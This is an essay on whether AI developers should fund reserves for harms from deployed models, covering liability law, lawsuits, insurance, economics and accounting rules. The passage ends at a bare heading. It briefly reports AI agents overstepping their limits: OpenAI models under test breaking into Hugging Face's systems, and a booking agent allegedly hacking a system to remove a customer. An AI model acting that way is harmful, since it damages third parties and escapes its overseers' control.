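# Should AI developers set aside reserves for future harms from deployed models?

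## What a reserve is, and who pays for AI harm now

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models and release them to the public and to other businesses. A released model can do damage for years. A chatbot may worsen a user's mental illness. An AI agent, a program that acts on websites and accounts by itself, may break into a system that its user only wanted to query. The cost then falls on the injured person, the business that used the model, an insurer, the developer or the taxpayer. A reserve for future harm is a way to decide in advance who will pay. Some older industries already have such rules. Coal companies in the United States must provide a financial guarantee that they will restore the land before they dig, and the owners of nuclear plants pay into trusts for dismantling them. AI developers mostly have no comparable duty.

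### Two meanings of "reserve"

Accountants and the public use the word "reserve" for different things. To accountants, a reserve is a liability that a company records for a cost it expects to pay, and recording it does not set any cash aside. The public uses the word for a set-aside fund, which is cash or securities that a company keeps apart to spend only on stated harms or duties. A legislator who wants AI companies to "hold reserves" usually means a fund. A finance chief who says the company has "reserved for" a lawsuit means the accounting entry.

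A company can record a liability and still lack the cash to pay it. Suppose a software company has $10 million in the bank, no other assets and no debts. A customer sues, and the company's lawyers expect it to lose and owe $4 million. The company records a $4 million expense and a $4 million liability, which reduces its net worth to $6 million but leaves its bank balance unchanged. A few months later it spends $9 million on servers, which it is free to do. Its accounts still balance, but it has only $1 million in cash when the court orders it to pay the $4 million. If it sells the servers in a hurry for $2 million, the customer collects only $3 million of what it is owed.

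Shareholders and lenders could learn from the accounting reserve that the company was poorer than its bank balance suggested, but the reserve did not stop the company from spending the money. Had the company moved $4 million into a separate trust account when the customer sued, it could have bought only $6 million of servers, and the customer would have collected in full. A company can also pay into a fund for harms that nobody has yet suffered without recording an accounting reserve for them, since accounting rules require a recorded loss to stem from something that has already happened.

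Several instruments can hold or promise the money. With insurance, the company pays a premium and the insurer pays covered claims up to a limit. With a surety bond, a third party promises to pay a regulator if the company fails to carry out a stated duty, and can then seek repayment from the company. In a trust, an independent trustee holds the assets and releases them only for the purposes stated in its founding document. In a shared pool, the members of an industry together cover an accident at any one of them, either by paying in beforehand or by owing a payment afterwards.

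### How a developer comes to owe money

These instruments pay out only if someone has a right to be paid, and for AI harm that right is still patchy. In the United States, most liability for accidental harm rests on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes this duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, though the duty is narrower for emotional and reputational injury than for physical injury and property damage. Someone who has never used a developer's model can therefore sue, but must show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding it. The industry still has few settled norms for what counts as careful.

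Some lawyers want to drop the requirement to prove carelessness. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, as American courts already hold for unusually dangerous activities. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful, though negligence suits can still push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security. Ramakrishnan argues in a law-review article that courts should keep negligence but extend it to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, and should let such a case reach a jury without further proof of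 carelessness.

The dispute affects the size of any reserve. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm its models still cause, so a reserve that covered only its legal liability would be smaller than one that covered all the harm. Under strict liability, the two amounts would be closer.

Product liability is a second route. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless, but American courts have not settled whether software, let alone a chatbot, counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died to proceed with a product-liability claim against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The remaining route is a contract claim, which only customers can bring. They can claim only what the developer promised them, within the limits the contract sets.

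Responsibility may also be shared among several parties. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The model's maker, the cloud provider, the firm that built the agent and the user could each be partly responsible. In other cases, patients have sued health insurers, not AI developers, over AI systems that allegedly denied them care.

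The European Union has gone further than the United States with its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It expressly defines software as a product, and claimants need not prove fault. They must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that still controls its software through updates cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. Article 15 forbids contract terms and national laws that limit what the injured person can recover. Claims generally expire after ten years, so a developer that releases a model in 2027 could face claims well into the 2030s.

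The directive still leaves large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. A developer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a good deal for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

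Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, with drafts in twelve more countries. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it applies from 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) describes the new rules as covering apps, cloud services and AI systems. On 4 December, digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that Austria had only a ministry draft, whose consultation had closed on 12 November, and no government bill. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a company, because a directive binds governments.

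The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. Some members of the European Parliament want a replacement, including one interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parties that normally vote together in the Parliament disagree on the issue.

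The Product Liability Directive comes close to addressing reserves in Article 8(5), which lets a member state use or create a compensation scheme, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist. The article does not require states to do so or companies to contribute.

### Harms already on record

The largest sum that an AI developer is known to have agreed to pay was for the way it gathered training data, so a rule limited to harm that models cause after release would not have covered it. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying books without permission. The judge, William Alsup, found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval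 in July 2026. AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, of which authors and publishers had claimed about 91%. Some class members objected that this was too little, but the judge rejected their objection, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The case took about two years from the first complaint to final approval, which gave Anthropic time to record the debt and raise the money.

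Deaths and mental illness are closer to what most people mean by harm from a deployed model. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. By August 2026 Axios had counted a dozen pending suits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a public nuisance. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle the Florida case against Character.AI, along with suits by families in other states, on undisclosed terms. Such private settlements may compensate the families, but outsiders don't learn what such a death costs a developer, and no court rules on whether the developer was at fault.

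Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, one of them unreleased, which it had been testing for hacking ability. In a commentary written that week, *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility in such cases to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the models, but considers it too early to tell whether OpenAI broke any law. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. In *AI-on-AI Incidents*, JAMS, an American arbitration and mediation body, describes the extent of the harm as still under investigation.

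Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test, so it cannot claim compensation under a contract, but no contractual cap limits what it can recover either. It would have to sue in negligence or under computer-crime statutes. The EU directive would not help a victim in its position, because it compensates only natural persons. The directive also exempts a developer that proves it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would probably be true of an unreleased model under test.

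Finding the responsible party was also difficult. According to *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days and still could not determine which model was behind them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory, but only OpenAI's own investigation confirmed this. If the developer had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue, and even a large reserve cannot compensate a victim who does not know which developer holds it.

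### Who pays today

When a model harms a business customer, the contract largely determines who pays. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap the developer's liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a month for access to a model, and an error by the model costs it $5 million. Under the cap, the firm can recover at most $240,000, less than 5% of its loss. It may then try to pass the rest on through its own terms of service. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how these caps shift the remaining risk from developers to the businesses that use their models, and from those businesses to consumers.

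Copyright is the main exception. In the second half of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers, and pay the damages, if they are sued because a model's output infringes a copyright. This promise, called an indemnity, typically lapses if the customer set out to infringe or switched off the safeguards. When it holds, the twelve-month cap normally doesn't apply, so a developer with many customers has taken on a liability of unknown size. The cap usually still applies to other kinds of error, such as bad advice or a destructive action by an agent.

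Strangers and injured consumers have signed no such business contract, and their claims, if successful, fall directly on the developer. Its insurers pay first, to the extent that it has cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. That is a fifth of the copyright settlement Anthropic agreed to, and OpenAI is defending copyright suits from the *New York Times* and from authors, as well as the suits over deaths. By a count that CSIS cites, generative-AI lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, from a small base. Insurers are asking state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Anthropic has advertised for someone to run its insurance programme, which includes cover for cyber risks, professional errors in technology, and its directors. The job includes designing "alternative risk-transfer strategies", meaning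 ways of shifting a loss to others without an ordinary policy.

The developer pays whatever insurance doesn't cover out of its general assets. CSIS reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the $1.5 billion settlement from its balance sheet, and the company has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. This works as long as the company has enough money when the claim falls due, but victims have no priority over the chip suppliers, landlords and lenders it also owes.

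The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, public since 26 October 2026, warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The passage gives no probability or dollar figure. Lawyers draft such warnings broadly to protect the company against later shareholder suits, and Anthropic's fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages.

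## Deciding whether money must be set aside in advance

A developer is judgment-proof if it owes more in damages than its assets can cover. Its victims go without the rest, which is the obvious reason to require money in advance. Economists add that companies take less care to prevent accidents when they could not pay for all the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000. He will treat that liability as if it were $30,000, since he cannot lose more than he has.

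### Why a developer may take too little care

Suppose a hypothetical developer has $30 billion of assets that could pay claims, and each year there is a 1% chance that its models cause $50 billion of harm. Suppose for now that it is strictly liable for the full amount. The expected loss, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose only $30 billion, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $300 million a year. Other people bear the remaining $200 million of expected loss.

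Now suppose the developer could halve the chance of the accident by spending $200 million a year on testing and monitoring. That would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, so it is worth doing. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $150 million, so a developer that looks only at its own costs won't do it.

The developer may also release models that it ought to hold back. If a model earns $400 million a year and its expected harm is $500 million, but the developer expects to lose only $300 million, releasing it is still profitable for the developer. Even with the testing programme, the remaining harm and the programme's cost total $450 million, which is more than the model earns.

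In Shavell's model, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care. The lower its assets, the less it spends, and below some level it spends nothing.

Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing. If courts regard the $200 million programme as due care, the developer will pay for it, because skipping it would mean an expected loss of $300 million. Shavell accordingly finds the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, unless the developer's assets are too small. In this example, a developer with less than $20 billion would skip the programme, because it would expect to lose less than $200 million by being careless. *On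 the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later response to Shavell, reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money, as safety testing does. Shavell's ranking still holds for the example developer, because $200 million is so small beside its $30 billion in assets.

Negligence works less well for AI than this suggests. Courts must be able to tell whether a developer took due care, which is hard without settled norms. The careful developer also pays nothing for the remaining $250 million a year of expected harm, so it can still profit from models that do more harm than good.

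A set-aside fund does not correct the developer's incentives by itself. If the example developer moves $10 billion of its $30 billion into a trust, victims can rely on that $10 billion, but the most the developer can lose is still $30 billion, and the testing programme still looks too expensive. Someone has to cover the missing $20 billion, whether the shareholders, an insurer, or the other companies in the industry, as with American nuclear plants. An outside guarantor would expect to pay out an average of $200 million a year, which is 1% of $20 billion, and would charge at least that. The developer would then face the full expected cost of $500 million and would have no reason to release the model that earns $400 million.

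The example developer would also run the testing programme if the guarantor could tell careful developers from careless ones and halved its fee for those that ran it. The developer would then save $100 million in fees and $150 million in its own expected losses, more than the programme costs. If the guarantor can't tell the difference and charges everyone the same, the developer saves only $150 million and doesn't run the programme. Insuring the whole $50 billion would then make things worse, because a developer with nothing of its own at stake would skip even cheap precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that when insurers can't observe care, simply requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets can work better than compulsory insurance. Cyber insurance offers the nearest evidence on whether insurers can judge how much care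 goes into software.

Shavell suspects that most such rules exist because legislators want victims compensated, but he doubts that this is the best justification for them. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. A survey he cites found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. A legislator who cares mainly about compensation should therefore consider who can claim from a fund, and at what cost, as carefully as the fund's size.

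### Which firms could not pay

The gap depends on the firm's assets. Under strict liability, richer and poorer firms facing the same 1% yearly chance of $50 billion of harm would bear very different shares of the expected $500 million a year.

| Firm | Assets that could pay | Expected loss the firm bears each year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its share offering | $131 billion | $500 million | 100% |
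| Example developer | $30 billion | $300 million | 60% |
| Start-up | $1 billion | $10 million | 2% |
| Thin subsidiary | $100 million | $1 million | 0.2% |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement is about 1% of that. Anthropic can pay ordinary claims without a reserve, so the judgment-proof argument gives no reason to require one for them. The case for requiring a reserve depends on Anthropic's finances in the 2030s, when claims over today's models could still arrive. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times what it had on hand, so a fall in revenue could leave little for victims.

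Even without a catastrophe, a start-up with $20 million of assets could become insolvent after three wrongful-death judgments of $10 million each. It is less certain whether start-ups could also cause the largest harms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If so, dangerous capabilities will reach firms with few assets soon after they reach the leading developers.

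Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and later close. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model, and victims have nobody left to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from defendants whom victims cannot reach, which earlier economists had treated as the same thing. A firm with $1 billion that expects to close within two years would pass any test of its assets on the day of release, but it has little to fear from harm that surfaces in the fourth year. Only money that remains available after the firm closes would help, such as money held in a trust or paid in advance for an insurance policy. If the shareholders get back whatever remains after some years, they also have a reason to be careful about what the firm releases.

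A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by putting its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets. If a parent with $100 billion uses a subsidiary that holds $100 million, courts normally treat the two as separate. Victims can then collect from the parent only if they persuade a court to disregard the separation, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell's remedy is to extend liability to the parent, which works best when the parent can observe how careful the subsidiary is, as it can if it trained the model itself. Making the parent guarantee the subsidiary's debts would cost it little and would remove the liability advantage of using a subsidiary, so a separate fund would add less here than it does for a firm that may go out of business.

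Assets can also lose their value in the accident that creates the claims. Suppose half of the example developer's $30 billion is in AI chips and shares in other AI companies, and a disaster wipes out two-thirds of the value of that half. The developer could then pay only $20 billion, and its own expected loss falls to $200 million. A high share price before the disaster would not help, because a company can raise money by selling new shares only while investors want them. Cash or government bonds in a trust would keep their value, which is the best argument for requiring a fund even from a rich developer. But a fund could not cover every disaster. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, which argues for stricter liability, law professor Gabriel Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the damages would be $10 trillion, and Anthropic's $131 billion would pay about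 1% of them.

The argument for advance funding also depends on who is likely to be harmed, and is strongest when the victims are strangers to the firm or consumers who cannot judge the risk. Shavell argues that customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer without any funding rule. This roughly describes a business that reads a liability cap before it buys access to a model, but not a teenager talking to a companion chatbot, or Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

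### Liability, private verifiers and direct rules

Several proposals would address the same harms without making anyone set money aside. One is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the design and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. The bill would make developers strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over any 12 months. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and developers could no longer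 use contracts to make their customers cover such losses.

The summary lists no duty to insure or to hold money. Under strict liability, the developer in the example would owe the full $50 billion but still be unable to pay $20 billion of it. The institute describes failures on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", which is hard to reconcile with relying on lawsuits to pay for them. One provision would narrow the gap by making every frontier developer in the chain behind a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. This helps when another company in the chain is solvent, but not when one company built the model alone.

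Weil recognises that bankruptcy weakens liability, and proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. If a model does modest harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger, the developer would pay for the danger as well. Suppose victims can collect at most $30 billion in any one case. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, the threat of losing $30 billion in each deters as much as the threat of a $30 trillion judgment for the catastrophe. If only ten occur, it deters no more than the threat of a $300 billion judgment. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and judges would have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. Weil would also require insurance and, if near misses proved rare, government approval before release.

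Liability and advance funding depend on each other more than the debate between them suggests. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is useless without legal liability, since a firm that will never have to pay for harm has nothing to insure and its premium will not reflect the harm it might cause. They also argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, whereas a court can measure harm that has happened. This counts against advance funding too, because a regulator would have to estimate the same risk to decide how large a fund should be.

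Other proposals would replace some lawsuits with private inspection. Ball proposes that government authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to a fast-changing technology and that competing verifiers could try different methods. But the legal protection would also reduce compensation for victims. If half of the example developer's 1% risk came from misuse, joining would halve its own expected loss to $150 million and leave others to bear $350 million, unless the verifiers also made accidents rarer. Weil and Arnold object that such a safe harbour, which gives immunity to firms that meet set conditions, removes the reason to take any precaution that the verifier doesn't require.

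The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those that spend more on AI. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the spending test includes a developer's affiliates, so a company can't escape the higher tiers by splitting itself up. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, none of which requires setting money aside. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a June draft that called for audits twice a year by licensed verifiers and gave the verifiers a liability shield. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of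 AI models*. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's bill record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it in committee in early September.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a modest pilot programme from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, with no more than five approved verifiers. A developer can show a court that its model passed, but only when a private party sues it over injury or property damage of the kind the verifier assessed. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it passed causes the harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. Legislators did not grant immunity, and they had already cut a safe-harbour programme from an earlier AI bill, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill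 Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Fathom, an advocacy group where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, welcomed the pilot.

The first official evaluation is due at the end of 2028, so nobody can yet say whether verification reduces harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. If that is right, a certificate is weak grounds for excusing a developer from paying, though it could help set an insurance premium.

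Direct regulation binds rich and poor firms alike. A rule that orders the example developer to run the $200 million testing programme works even if the developer has no assets. Shavell sees two limits. Regulators must know which precautions to demand, and a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it will do too much of the risky activity. Weil thinks the first limit is close to decisive for advanced AI, because no one yet knows which precautions would make such systems safe. American states have so far asked mostly for information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* contrasts Connecticut's rules for frontier developers, which only protect whistleblowers, with broader laws like those in California and New York, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such duties may prevent some accidents, but they don't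 provide compensation after one. Shavell suggests combining imperfect remedies, and a legislator could add a funding duty to direct regulation.

### What a funding rule would cost

Critics can fairly object that a developer cannot use money held in a trust. Suppose the example developer has to keep $500 million in government bonds that pay 4%, when it could have earned 10% in its business. It gives up $30 million a year, which is tolerable. A fund for the whole $50 billion would cost $3 billion a year on the same assumptions, to cover an expected loss of $500 million. Requiring each firm to prefund its worst case is therefore wasteful, and insurance or a shared pool is a better way to cover a large, improbable loss. The claim that a fund would take money from safety research lacks evidence. The money could as easily come from computing, on which developers spend heavily.

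Shavell's 2005 paper supports the claim that funding rules favour large incumbents, though only with a proof in an economic model. It shows that a minimum-asset rule shuts out some firms whose work is worth more than the harm it risks, so the best minimum is always below the full harm. In one of his examples, set here in millions of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Firms that would gain $15 million from the activity should go ahead, and firms that would gain $5 million should not. A regulator who relies on assets alone has to require $50 million, because a firm with less would expect to lose under $5 million and would go ahead even if it stood to gain only that much. This rule also bars firms that should go ahead but have less than $50 million. If firms may instead buy full insurance for $10 million, the bad projects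 stop being profitable and any good firm with $10 million can take part.

Insurance would thus remove much of the disadvantage for small developers, and firms that can borrow against future profits could pay the premium even without the cash. Most start-ups still could not afford the $500 million premium in the main example, but the rule should arguably stop a start-up that cannot finance the expected harm of its own model. A badly drawn threshold is the greater danger. Ball notes that a fixed threshold set for today's most advanced models will come to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Both the model bill and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

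A premium or deposit based on foreseeable harm would be higher for companies that release model weights, and harder for them to recover from customers. These companies often cannot monitor how people use a model, they cannot withdraw it, and users can strip out its safeguards with little computing power, as Ball acknowledges. They also earn nothing from copies that others run. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from versions that other people have modified. Ball judged in 2025 that the scientific and competitive benefits of open models probably outweighed their extra risks, but warned that this could change. Nobody has measured how many releases the financial burden would prevent, and part of that burden arises because a developer who gives up control of a model cannot limit the harm later.

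Developers might also move to countries without such a rule. Weil concedes this risk and partly answers it by noting that a foreign developer can still be liable to the people it injures. But a victim who wins in court collects little if the developer has no assets in the country, so Weil's approach would need treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Advance funding has an advantage over liability alone here, because a government can demand proof of the money before it lets a company sell access to a model, and then doesn't need to recover assets from abroad. People could still download a model's weights from a foreign server, though.

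## What accounting rules let a developer record

Accounting rules almost never let an AI developer record a liability for harm its models will cause in the future, however likely that harm is. They do allow a few liabilities that developers will need.

American companies account for uncertain losses under ASC 450, part of US accounting principles. Listed companies in the European Union and many other countries use the international equivalent, IAS 37.

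### The American tests

A loss contingency is a possible loss from a past event that a later event, such as a verdict, will confirm or rule out. Under ASC 450, a company must record the loss as an expense and a liability if it is probable that the company had already incurred the liability at the date of the accounts and the company can reasonably estimate the amount.

The standard defines "probable" as likely and gives no percentage. The accounting firm Deloitte's handbook, *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, puts the threshold at 70% or more and notes that accountants generally treat a chance of 10% or less as remote. A loss between those two levels is "reasonably possible." The company does not record it, but must describe it in the notes to the accounts and either estimate the possible loss or state that it cannot. KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) presents this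 as a decision tree with three results: record and disclose, disclose only, or do neither.

A company must record a probable loss even if it can only estimate a range. It records the best estimate within the range, or the lowest figure if none is a better estimate than the others. The standard gives the example of a company that expects to lose a trial and pay between $3 million and $9 million. If no figure in that range is a better estimate than the others, the company records $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. If $4 million is the best estimate, it records that and discloses a possible further loss of up to $5 million.

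The range of possible losses can be very wide in copyright suits against AI developers. American law generally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top figure reserved for wilful infringement. A suit by the music publisher Concord against Anthropic covers 21,231 works, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based on filings and court records, puts the maximum at $3.18 billion. The minimum is about $16 million. If Anthropic thought it would probably lose, and no other amount in the range seemed a better estimate, it would record $16 million, or half a percent of the maximum.

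A company records nothing while a loss is only reasonably possible. Anthropic states in its prospectus that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training AI models (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Unsettled law like this supports a judgment that a loss is not yet probable, but the company must still make that judgment, even if its lawyer has written a letter promising a vigorous defence.

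### The international tests

IAS 37 sets a lower threshold and usually produces a larger figure. "Probable" there means more likely than not. The company then records its best estimate of the cost of settling the obligation, according to ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. When every figure in a range is equally likely, the best estimate is the midpoint. A developer that will probably lose a suit costing between $3 million and $9 million, with every figure in that range equally likely, would therefore record $6 million.

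| Chance of losing | Recorded under ASC 450 | Recorded under IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60% | Nothing | $6 million |
| 80% | $3 million | $6 million |

The developer would disclose the suit in all six cases. An investor comparing an American developer with a European one should therefore expect the European accounts to record the same lawsuit earlier and at a higher amount.

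The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IAS 37, proposed amendments to it in November 2024 but has not finished them. Its decisions so far are tentative, and on 18 November 2026 it was still deciding how companies would make the transition, according to its parent body, the IFRS Foundation (2026).

The board's proposal on discount rates matters for long-delayed harm. Companies discount payments due years from now, and the board wants to stop them from raising the rate to reflect the risk that they will not pay. A $1 billion payment due in ten years, discounted at 4%, is a liability of about $676 million. If the company added six percentage points for its own default risk, the liability would fall to about $386 million, so a company more likely to default would report a smaller liability for the same payment.

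The board would also rewrite the test for when an obligation begins. IFRS Foundation's *Project update* (2026) describes a past event as one in which the company has gained a specific benefit or taken a specific action, and "will or may have to" transfer something as a result. The new wording probably doesn't cover future AI harm, even though releasing a model is a specific action. The developer would still need a present obligation to somebody, and payment would still have to be probable, so a 1% chance of disaster would not qualify.

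### Why future harm stays out

ASC 450 bars companies from recording liabilities for "general or unspecified business risks". It gives the example of a company with a fleet of vehicles, which should not record a liability for accidents the vehicles may cause, even if it can estimate the cost well. Likewise, the example developer must record nothing for its expected loss of $500 million a year, even if an accident is nearly certain, because it owes nothing until one happens. IAS 37 leads to the same result because it requires an existing obligation.

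American companies once kept the kind of reserve that advocates want AI developers to keep. Before the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued Statement 5 in 1975, many firms without fire insurance charged their profits every year, as though paying a premium, and deducted actual fire losses from the accumulated balance. Statement 5, now part of ASC 450, ended the practice. The charges moved costs between years without making companies any safer, and they let managers inflate the balance in good years. Deloitte advises companies not to call recorded loss contingencies "reserves".

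Insurers fought hardest against the rule, arguing that they could predict the cost of hurricanes from past ones and already did so to set premiums. They lost, partly because nobody can reliably predict the losses over the short life of a policy. An insurer that sold cover against AI catastrophes also couldn't record a reserve for one until it happened.

A developer could reply that the past event is the release of the model, and that later injuries merely follow from it. ASC 450's treatment of dangerous products gives this argument some support. A company that discovers a hazard in a drug or toy it has sold may have to record a loss for injury claims that nobody has made yet, if those claims are probable and it can estimate them.

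How far these examples apply to AI probably depends on who runs the model. A developer that has published a model's weights is like the toy maker, because other people hold the copies. If it discovers that the model recommends lethal drug combinations, it may have a loss to record. A developer that runs the model on its own servers is more like the owner of the vehicle fleet. It can stop the model from giving new answers, just as the owner can stop the fleet from making new journeys, so it can record losses only for answers the model has already given. Either way, the developer needs to have found a particular defect, because the standard excludes general business risks such as the possibility that powerful models are dangerous.

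### How a statute changes the entry

A legislature can create duties whose cost a company must record, although it cannot make the company record the cost of an accident that has not happened yet. Deloitte illustrates this with two recalls. In the first, a drug company discovers that it has shipped 8,500 bottles of children's medicine with the wrong dosing cups. No law requires a recall, so the company records the cost on the day it announces one. In the second, a mattress seller discovers in March that its sofa bed breaks a federal fire standard, and it announces a recall in April. It records the cost in March because the regulator would have forced a recall anyway. If a statute required developers to withdraw any model that failed a stated safety test, a developer would likewise have to record the cost of withdrawal once it knew of the failure and could estimate the cost.

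A developer could also record a compulsory payment into a compensation fund, though not the harm that the payment covered. Deloitte describes tobacco companies that settle with a government by agreeing to make yearly payments based on market share for as long as they stay in the industry. Each company records the cost only as it makes the sales that trigger it. By analogy, a law charging developers 1% of revenue for a victims' fund would produce an expense every quarter. If a levy applied only above a revenue threshold, a developer using international standards might not record it until later in the year, after crossing the threshold. In *Targeted improvements to IAS 37*, the accounting firm Forvis Mazars expects the proposed amendments to spread such charges over the period before the threshold is crossed.

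US accounting rules do not let a company record a liability based on a law that has not been enacted, even if the company is sure it will pass. Under these rules, an EU directive counts as enacted in a member state only once that state has written it into its own law. Until a country has done this for the revised Product Liability Directive, a developer following US rules cannot record a liability there based on the directive.

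### The warranty reserve

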